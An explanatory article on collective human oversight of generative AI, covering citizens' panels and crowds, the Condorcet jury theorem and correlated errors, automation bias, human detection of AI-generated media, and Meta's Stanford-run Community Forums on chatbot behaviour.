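# Collective human oversight of generative AI output: how it scales and whom it represents

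## What collective oversight of AI output means

In collective oversight of AI output, a group of people, rather than one reviewer, sets the rules for what a generative AI system may produce, judges its output, or orders a correction. The group may be a few dozen residents who meet over several weekends, or thousands of volunteers who never speak to one another. Companies and researchers have tried both, mostly as experiments. Much of the disagreement about such groups concerns power, because the company that trains a model usually decides what to do with the group's verdict.

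### Generative models and how developers shape them

A generative model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data and uses them to produce new material of the same kind. A large language model, the type behind ChatGPT, builds an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its output may be an essay, computer code, or an action such as sending an email through a connected tool. Other generative models produce pictures and video. Because the model usually picks with some randomness, the same question can produce different answers, and nobody can list and check every possible output beforehand.

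A model trained only to continue text will imitate the bad parts of its sources along with the good, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring function r to many such choices, commonly assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), and then adjusts the model towards answers with high scores. Because one function represents all the raters, the fit averages away any standing disagreement between groups of them. Constitutional training, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles. Developers have a model criticise and revise its own drafts against those principles, and a model also replaces the raters in choosing between answers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released the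 first draft of its own written principles in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

A group can supply the ratings or write the principles. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public wrote the principles by vote.

### Three points at which a group can act

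Suppose a town council puts a chatbot on its website. A group can act *before output* by setting rules. For example, residents might meet and decide that the chatbot may explain how to appeal against a parking fine but may not predict whether the appeal will succeed. A group can act *on output* by rating or blocking single items. Volunteers might read some of the draft answers each day and hold back one that gives the wrong polling station. A group can also act *after output* by investigating, correcting or stopping the system. If forty tenants had received a wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, a residents' committee could read the logs, have the council write to all forty, and keep the housing feature off until someone found the cause.

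A rule set before a model produces output applies to every later answer without anyone having to read them all, provided that the developer can get the model to follow it. Setting such rules is also the work best suited to a slow body such as a citizens' assembly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because that job does not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. By the same reasoning, a body that meets over several months is poorly suited to responding in the first hours after a failure. Judging individual items after they are produced requires people who are available every day, such as the volunteers who rate explanatory notes on posts for Community Notes on the platform X.

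Writers on single supervisors use a similar division. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who intervenes in exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews performance as a whole. Approval in the loop is work on output, while the role over the loop includes both setting rules beforehand and reviewing afterwards. The fit is loose because researchers designed these schemes for classifiers, programs that sort cases and pass the result to a person. An AI agent that sends an email itself leaves no time for review unless its designers build in a pause.

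### Deliberation and aggregation, panels and crowds

Groups reach decisions in two basic ways. In deliberation, participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Aggregation combines separate votes, ratings or rankings into one result. Many procedures use both, as when a group deliberates for weeks and then votes.

Deliberation gives people the chance to reach an informed view, but it takes time. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who works on democratic methods for governing technology, writes in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) that a thousand people talking at once make noise, and that if they take turns the meeting lasts for days. At three minutes each, a thousand speakers need 50 hours. A million need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time sittings. Conveners therefore limit the number of participants. *Accountable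 Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives 200 to 500 participants as typical of deliberative polling, a format that surveys people before and after they discuss an issue, and says that facilitation becomes impractical beyond that. This limit is probably not strict, since Meta, according to a 2023 article in Fortune, ran forums with 6,000 randomly selected users by splitting them into small groups. However, each participant in a split forum hears only a handful of the others.

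Aggregation has no comparable limit. Ovadya describes "collective response systems", which work in three steps. Everyone may write a short answer to a prompt. Everyone then rates a subset of the answers, and software can estimate how they would have rated the rest. Finally, the system returns the answers that best represent the group. The designer has to define "best", for example as the most votes overall or the most support across political divides. A cycle can take as little as five minutes. Ovadya concedes that a single cycle produces gut opinion rather than considered judgement, and he recommends using such systems to complement deeper deliberation where that is possible. Ordinary polls share this weakness. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polling on AI regulation gives only broad indicators of how the public may evaluate a proposal.

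The two kinds of group most common in this field divide in roughly the same way. A citizens' panel deliberates on behalf of a population. Its members are usually drawn from that population by stratified lottery, a random selection that keeps the mix of age, region and other characteristics close to the population's. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states, who met for three sessions over three months, discussed AI among other subjects, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. A crowd is larger, and its members are usually self-selected or recruited and rate items separately.

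A crowd can review far more material than a panel and can keep doing so, but it consists of whoever turns up. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that a process with self-selected participants may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that a decision was fairly made and well considered, whether or not they like it. They think a representative panel chosen by lot has a stronger claim. Some self-selection remains because people can decline the invitation, which is partly why organisers of good panels pay participants and cover childcare. But a panel is slower and reviews less material; 150 people who meet three times could not read even one day of a popular chatbot's answers.

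### How the idea took shape in 2023

Ovadya had argued since 2021 that social media companies should hand difficult policy questions to representative panels, an approach he called platform democracy. He worked with Twitter on a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. In February 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that he wanted the same for generative AI. *Ovadya* (2023), an excerpt posted on Equality by Lot, a blog about selection by lot, describes the main parts of the proposal. Companies would choose people so that everyone affected has an equal chance of selection, pay them, give them experts and neutral facilitators, and let them decide on the limits for the AI. He argued that this would also help the companies, since OpenAI was under attack for perceived liberal bias and such a process would let it explain concretely how it sets its policies.

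Ovadya was partly objecting to the word "democratizing". The head of Stability AI, a company that releases image models for anyone to use, was saying that he was "democratizing AI". Ovadya replied, in remarks reproduced by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), that it would be nice to use actual democratic processes to find out what people want. Seger and colleagues later distinguished systematically between democratising a model's use, through wide access, and governing it democratically, which might well lead to a decision to restrict access.

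Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (October 2023) sets out a fuller design, with bodies of 40 to 800 people who often spend forty hours or more on a question. A company, or several together, might convene one every quarter to update the "AI constitution" of its models, with an independent outside organisation running the process. The essay argues for investment, and its evidence comes mainly from panels on other subjects.

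A related call came from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, a position paper with no experiment, Cooper (2023) asked how human feedback training might expand to include deliberation. Cooper noted that ChatGPT's users could approve or disapprove of an individual answer and indicate a better one, but could not discuss with anyone what the system should say or where it should operate. People affected by ChatGPT without using it, such as teachers whose pupils used it, had no part in this feedback.

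OpenAI funded the first sizeable set of trials. In May 2023 it offered ten $100,000 grants for prototypes of a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 participants and to publish its findings by 20 October, fourteen weeks after the planned selection date. The suggested questions were about model behaviour, such as under what conditions an assistant may give medical or legal advice, and whom an image model should show when asked only for "a CEO". OpenAI wrote that it cared more about better methods than about the answers, and that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, "at least for now".

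OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what was learned by ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Many teams found that public opinion shifted often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the results of a single consultation may soon be out of date. The Collective Dialogues team produced policy guidelines with more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. Its process was built to find proposals with support across parties, though, so the figure shows that such proposals exist but is weak evidence of how far the parties agreed in general. In every session, the team also met a small group who believed that restricting an assistant's answers was always wrong, and majority voting overrode them. These findings are early ones, drawn from a sponsor's summaries of short pilots.

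OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. By August 2025 it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people broadly agreed with the document and that OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

### Four tests

A group can meet, vote and publish without providing any real oversight. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. Four questions help to establish whether a group's oversight works: whether the group judges well, whether it represents the people affected, whether it keeps up with the volume of output, and whether anyone has to follow its decisions.

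People who oversee AI output do not always judge it well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Neither result shows whether a group that confers would correct such errors or spread them.

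A panel can judge AI output well and still not represent the people affected by it, because its members may share one outlook. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of what the models did. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor digital access. A panel recruited only online may therefore approve of AI output more than the affected population would.

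*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) starts from the premise that people can rarely supervise every algorithmic decision directly, and concludes that oversight has to become a capacity spread through society. That leaves open who examines which output. *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a platform where AI agents deliberate for people, calls it an open question how to scale deliberation while keeping its virtues. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* prefers a global, in-person process but doubts that there is enough time left to organise one.

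The last question is how much authority participants have. OpenAI kept the power to decide what became of its grant teams' results, and the European Commission said that its panel's proposals would "inform" its work, which commits it to very little. Some writers want the public to have more power. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one, according to an article from Democracy Without Borders. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for an assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments, because evaluators who are engaged by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival state.

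## When a group judges better than one person

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter. The Condorcet jury theorem is the usual starting point for the claim that several reviewers of AI output are better than one. But the theorem's assumptions often don't hold for such reviewers, and adding reviewers can then make the group's judgment worse.

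### The Condorcet jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a chatbot has named the right polling station. Each person is right with probability p. Condorcet also assumed independence, meaning that knowing one person was right gives no clue as to whether another was. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n,

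where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to win the vote. For three people who are each right 60% of the time, it gives 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, a gain of about five percentage points over one person. A majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

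By the theorem, if p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, so the majority is likely to be right even when p is only slightly above one half. The opposite happens when p is slightly below one half. If each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 16% of the time, so asking one person would be more reliable.

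The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. If an expert who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time.

### Errors that people share

Independence is the assumption that fails most often, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to one another still see the same evidence and share a language and habits of thought, and these common causes push their votes in the same direction. For example, if a chatbot invents a convincing court case, all the reviewers read the same fabrication and may make the same mistake.

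A small calculation illustrates how misleading questions limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose that five questions in six are straightforward, and each person gets them right 65% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each person gets it right only 35% of the time. Each person's average accuracy is 60%, but the majority vote of a large group will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones.

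| Group size | 60% accurate, independent | 45% accurate, independent | 60% accurate on average, one question in six misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 83% |

In the last column, a million people would do no better than 101, since five sixths is the ceiling. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Beyond a certain size, giving reviewers better evidence helps more than adding reviewers.

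Shared errors similarly limit how accurate an average of numerical ratings can be. If each person's rating has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n ratings has variance σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). As the group grows, this variance falls toward ρσ² but never below it. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand ratings is about as precise as the average of five independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

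People's errors can be strongly correlated. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures this in existing collections of photograph labels, readings of the emotion in acted clips, and forecasts of world events. Three people all mislabelled the same photograph 39 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For the clips and the forecasts, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often. The figure for photographs is probably so high partly because people seldom mislabel a simple picture, so three independent errors on the same one would be very rare.

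*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer diagnosis experiment that shows how much accuracy committees lose when their members' errors aren't independent. Individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes of committees formed from their answers were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if the errors had been independent. The committees achieved about a third of the gain that the theorem predicts.

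### Whether discussion helps

If shared errors are the problem, letting people talk could make a group's judgment worse, and the forecasting data give this some support. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but three members of one team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.21 times as often as three people from different teams. Team membership may not have been random, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI and forecasting, cites earlier work in which just seeing other people's predictions reduced the diversity of opinion and could make the average prediction worse.

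But people who discuss a question also exchange reasons, and someone who knows a relevant fact can correct the rest. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people in an auditorium. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and everyone had 20 seconds to write down each estimate. The audience then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

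Averaging all the first estimates cut the error by 52% compared with a typical individual, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups, 20 people in all, gave an error 49% lower than averaging 1,400 people's first estimates. The agreed answers of only one or two groups did not beat the average of their own members' first estimates.

Answering a second time does not explain the gain, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% on the four questions that the groups did not discuss. The researchers also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. Discussion made estimates more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging revised estimates that each came from a different group gave 26% less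 error than averaging the same number from people in the same group.

The team repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, and four group answers from the laboratory again beat the average of the whole auditorium. The laboratory participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had reached agreement, well above "we averaged our estimates".

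The same team ran this repeat, and the main comparison uses only the 280 groups in which all five members gave valid answers, about a quarter of the audience. The questions were unusually suited to discussion, since a person who knows the height of one tall building can help four others estimate another. Later research reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) partly supports the idea. In a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues, social influence made politically divided crowds more accurate and less polarised. In a 2023 study by Baccini and colleagues, the outcome depended on how biased the participants were, and small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth. On this evidence, the safest approach for a body reviewing AI output is to let people discuss in several small groups that do not see each other's conclusions, then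 combine the results.

### Recognising AI-generated media

Whether such a body would do well depends first on what its members can see for themselves. A common test asks people whether an item is real or AI-generated. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort pictures from a deliberately difficult set of 120, and they were right 54% of the time. People did far better with portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), correctly identifying 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of generated ones. The generated portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which were current in the middle of 2025, so today's images may well be harder to detect. Accuracy clearly depends heavily on the test images, so no single percentage describes how well people detect AI images.

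*DF26* (2026) tested people on video clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, produced from the opening frames of real footage. Participants called only 25.2% of these clips fake, along with 24.0% of the real clips, so they essentially could not tell the two apart. On an even mix, a person would be right about 51% of the time, just above the one half that Condorcet's theorem seems to require. Yet a majority vote of 101 such people would pass nearly every clip as real, including the fakes. Voting helps on both kinds of item only if people do better than chance on each kind, which an overall accuracy above 50% does not guarantee.

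Groups whose members can discuss an item have judged somewhat better than individuals. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge pictures, videos and audio together. Some members post items whose origin they know, as a challenge. Anyone who calls an item AI-generated must explain why, and after 12 hours a moderation program publishes a score for how strongly the comments lean towards "AI". On 285 items with a confirmed answer, the comments leaned towards the correct answer 72% of the time. Calling every item real would have been right 58% of the time. Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, on a partly different set of items.

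The forum's members share a bias toward suspicion. They mistook 55 real items for AI and missed only 24 AI items. Over the year, the odds that they would wrongly flag a real item rose by about 16% a month. Elmas describes overall accuracy as declining, but the fall was not statistically significant, because the growing suspicion also helped members catch more AI items.

Elmas also counted votes among the commenters who explained their verdicts. The majority was right on only 45% of the 20 items with three such comments, mostly because two suspicious people outvoted one, and on 85% of the 27 items with four or more. These samples are tiny, and items that attract more explanations may be easier. A better argument for discussion is that one member who traces an item to its source, such as the original photograph, can settle the matter, whereas in a vote that person's verdict counts no more than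 anyone else's. Only 3.9% of the individual explanations cited a source, but 20.6% of the program's summaries of whole threads did.

In 2022, Groh and colleagues found that people and automated detectors made different mistakes on deepfakes, and that crowds who saw a detector's prediction could do better overall. Both generators and detectors have improved a great deal since.

Evidence on text is thinner. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large study in several countries in which people often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text. Because this result covers all three together, it reveals little about text in particular.

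In all these experiments, participants judged where an item came from. Reviewers of chatbot answers more often need to judge whether a statement is true. Being good at the first task doesn't necessarily help with the second, because people and machines both write true and false statements.

### Deferring to the machine

People checking a machine's answers can also show automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The bias can make them miss a problem the system failed to report, or follow advice they could have seen was wrong.

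Some of the clearest experiments are old and did not involve generative AI. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that it sometimes erred while the instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. It still improved their performance over the whole session.

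People appear to behave similarly with generative tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they held a favourable view of AI.

The size of automation bias depends heavily on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. Volunteer crowds and citizens' panels have few specialists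 on any subject, although a panel member who has given up several weekends is probably more careful than someone paid by the item.

### Whether a group protects against bad overseers

Johann Laux, who studies the law of AI oversight, argues that the rules should treat human overseers with suspicion, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He calls this institutionalising distrust and borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which regular elections and independent courts make officials more trustworthy by not taking their good conduct for granted. He proposes six design principles:

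- public justification, including evidence that the oversight works
- limited terms for overseers
- collective decisions
- limits on each institution's powers
- a right to appeal and hold overseers to account
- transparency about how the oversight operates

This scheme uses collective decisions because a group, such as a jury, is harder to corrupt than one person, and because its members' separate biases may cancel out. Laux is fairly confident about the first benefit but considers the second highly uncertain, since groups can also polarise or amplify their members' errors. The draft of the EU's AI Act that he analysed requires two people to confirm an identification by a remote biometric system. He suggests that the law should require a third person if the aim is better judgement. Two independent people who are each right 60% of the time will disagree in 48% of cases, which leaves the vote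 tied.

Automation bias is unlikely to cancel out across a group, because it pushes everyone the same way. In Skitka's first experiment, students resisted a wrong instruction about 35% of the time. If reviewers of AI output resisted at the same rate and voted independently, a majority vote would catch fewer of the AI's errors as the group grew: 28% with three reviewers, 15% with 11, and about 0.1% with 101.

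The result changes if a single objection is enough to hold an item back. Three such reviewers will then catch 72% of the errors, and 11 will catch about 99%. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of good answers, 11 of them will hold back 43% of the good answers. That many false alarms may be acceptable for advice on drug doses, but they would make an ordinary chatbot useless.

Even the veto works only if reviewers watch independently, and people working side by side may not. Skitka ran a second experiment with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. Participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If the members of each pair had watched independently, with either able to raise the alarm, pairs should have missed only about 10%. But pairs did no better than people working alone, either at noticing what the aid had missed or at resisting its wrong instructions,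 and Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports the same result. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve and could not press the buttons, so these pairs were a weak version of a group. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help. Teaching them about automation bias did, reducing the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on missed events.

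AI assistance does not always make people's errors more alike. In the cancer experiment, AI help during the task made individuals more accurate and their remaining errors more varied, which increased the benefit of voting. The effect therefore depends largely on how good the AI is and how people use it. One precaution is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which a person and an AI decide separately and a majority vote settles any disagreement.

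Laux's argument is thus stronger on incentives than on competence. Putting several people in charge makes it harder for a company to pressure any one of them. To improve the judgement itself, an organiser has to give the members different sources of information, collect their first verdicts separately and choose a voting rule that fits the likely error.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Everything so far assumes that an answer can be right or wrong, as when a chatbot states the deadline for an appeal. But whether a chatbot should discuss suicide methods with a novelist is largely a question of value, and people who agree on every fact may still answer it differently. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, we cannot infer that each of them is 60% likely to be correct, so the formula cannot turn their vote into near certainty.

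Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the jury theorems can apply without a full theory of moral truth, as long as a society has built its own standard before the group votes. The encyclopedia regards ambiguity as the more serious problem in politics. For example, if reviewers are asked whether a chatbot's answer about abortion is "balanced", one may check whether it states the law correctly while another considers whether both sides would accept it, so adding up their votes combines answers to two different questions.

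Many real tasks mix the two kinds. To decide whether an answer is harmful, reviewers must judge both what it is likely to cause and how much of that is acceptable. A group can separate these judgments by first agreeing on a rule, for example that the chatbot may explain how a medicine works but may not recommend a dose. Whether an answer breaks the rule is then close to a checkable question, so it makes sense again to speak of reviewers' accuracy. Their accuracy in applying the rule is not evidence that the rule is good.

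For the rule itself, organisers have to judge the group by other standards, such as whether its members understood the subject and resemble the people the rule affects. A bridging algorithm uses yet another standard, favouring items that people who usually disagree rate well. Discussion may also bring people closer together on a question of value, such as how cautious a chatbot ought to be, but researchers cannot look up the answer afterwards, as those in the auditorium could with the height of the Eiffel Tower.

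## Citizens' panels that deliberate on how AI should behave

Meta has run Community Forums on generative AI with Stanford University since 2023. These are some of the best documented panels on questions of value, such as whether a chatbot may flirt with its users. They use Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

A Deliberative Poll surveys the same people before and after giving them briefing material, time for discussion and access to experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in the October 2023 forum on the principles that chatbots should follow with their users.

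The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. People join these panels by choice, so the sample was not drawn at random from the whole population. In this first survey, people rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). About a third of them, 5,476 people, said they were interested in taking part in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group.

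People invited to the forum received briefing material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. Over one weekend, 1,545 of them met by video, in their own languages, in 166 groups of about ten. Software moderated the meetings by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answered in a plenary session. Participants then took the second survey. The control group took both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining a discussion.

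The researchers measure the effect of the forum on each proposal as

D = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. Subtracting the control group's change removes whatever moved everybody in those weeks, such as news about ChatGPT. In Brazil, for example, participants' rating for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.08 to 4.02. The control group's rating rose slightly, from 5.75 to 5.85. D is therefore about −1.15, the largest effect in any of the four countries.

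The subtraction is reliable only if the two groups are alike. Of the people invited to the forum, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey, so the participants were probably keener than the rest of an already interested group. Because the control group received no briefing, D also cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of reading the material or hearing the experts.

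### What the 2023 participants wanted

The table gives the weighted percentage of participants in favour of six proposals, before and after the forum.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
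| Be as human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Be as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user is informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

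Participants would accept a lot on data and human-likeness as long as the user knew about it. They were stricter about romance, which did not win majority support in any country even if the user was told.

Participants were divided on whether chatbots should be human-like. Spain was the only country where a majority ended in favour, at 54%, up from 38% before the forum. The published comparisons with the control group cover the two more specific proposals in the table, but not this general question. The forum significantly raised support for human-like chatbots that are open about being chatbots only in Spain. In the United States, the control group moved further towards supporting them than the participants did. German participants' support for human-like chatbots that don't disclose what they are fell by 0.69 points, but it also fell by 0.50 in the German control group, which had no briefing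 or discussion, so most of the participants' shift can't be attributed to the forum.

Of the 144 comparisons with a control group (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum clearly had some effect, but several of the individual results are probably noise. The effect was also uneven, with 11 significant results in Spain and only four in the United States. I would rely most on the finding that the forum reduced support for the undisclosed use of past conversations, because it was significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States.

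Some effects also depend as much on the control group as on the participants. The largest effect in Germany (D of about +1.0) was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Roughly half of it came from a fall of 0.53 in the control group's rating. German participants also became more willing to allow romantic use, but they had started 1.1 points below the control group, so part of the rise may be a drift back towards the average. Outright opposition barely changed, and most of the new supporters seem to have previously answered "don't know".

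Stanford's researchers point out that an opinion that stays the same after a weekend of counter-arguments is also a considered judgement. That is reasonable, but an unchanged rating doesn't show whether someone weighed the arguments or ignored them. The knowledge test gives some independent evidence. Participants in the four countries answered five factual questions before and after the forum, and scores rose in 19 of the 20 country-level results. In Germany, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40% to 60%. Yet after the forum, fewer than half of the participants in every country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work. This matters little for deciding whether users should be able to delete their chat history, but it would matter much more if a panel had to judge whether a safety measure was adequate.

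### The forums on AI agents

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which act on a person's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) lists two guiding questions: how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and another 1,033 were in the control group. Much as in 2023, participants weighed trade-offs over consent, transparency and human-like behaviour.

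As in 2023, the organisers recruited each country's sample separately, so this was in effect five smaller panels. They averaged fewer than 200 participants each, compared with nearly 400 the year before. If ratings varied as much as before, a shift of opinion had to be about 30% larger to be distinguishable from chance. A further forum on agents followed in November 2025, with 503 people in India and the United States.

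### Who sets the agenda

A panel can choose only among the options it is given, so the sponsor has considerable influence before anyone votes. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. It also selects the topics, looking for ones that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. The 2023 proposals covered a chatbot's sources, its use of personal data, its tone and its relationships with users. Participants did not vote on whether a company should release a chatbot or who should have the final say over its rules.

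The wording of a proposal can also favour one side. The proposals on past conversations were about whether chatbots should use them "to offer the best user experience", which mentions a benefit but no drawback. This wording could have biased the level of support, but it is fairly unlikely to have biased the measured change, because the briefing gave arguments against and the control group rated the same wording.

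The organisers built in several safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts, the small groups wrote the questions for those experts, and Stanford published the results. It is harder to judge how independent the experts were. Stanford describes them as "competing experts", but Meta's general account of its forums calls the panellists "industry experts", and people from one industry can disagree about a lot and still share its assumptions.

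After the forum, participants in all four countries were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to say that AI has a positive impact. Participants also became more aware of some faults. In the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. The agenda included restrictions that a company might not welcome, such as the limit on romantic conversations. This evidence does not suggest that Meta rigged the discussion, although a sceptic could take the more positive views of AI as a sign that the briefing favoured its products. Meta's control over the topic is the more serious limitation.

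### What the forums changed

In its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta says that teams across the company use the findings to inform product and policy decisions. The only product change it describes followed a forum on bullying in virtual reality, after which Meta added "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools available to creators on its Horizon platform. Meta says the forum played "a direct role" in this, and no outside evidence confirms or contradicts that claim. Meta lists no product change in the overview that came from the forums on generative AI.

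Those forums may still have had some influence. Meta says they often address long-term questions, so public input may affect several decisions over a number of years, but nobody outside the company can verify this. A better test would be for Meta to list the proposals that most participants supported and say whether it had adopted each one, and if not, why. For example, more than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship, a proposal specific enough for a company to accept or reject publicly.

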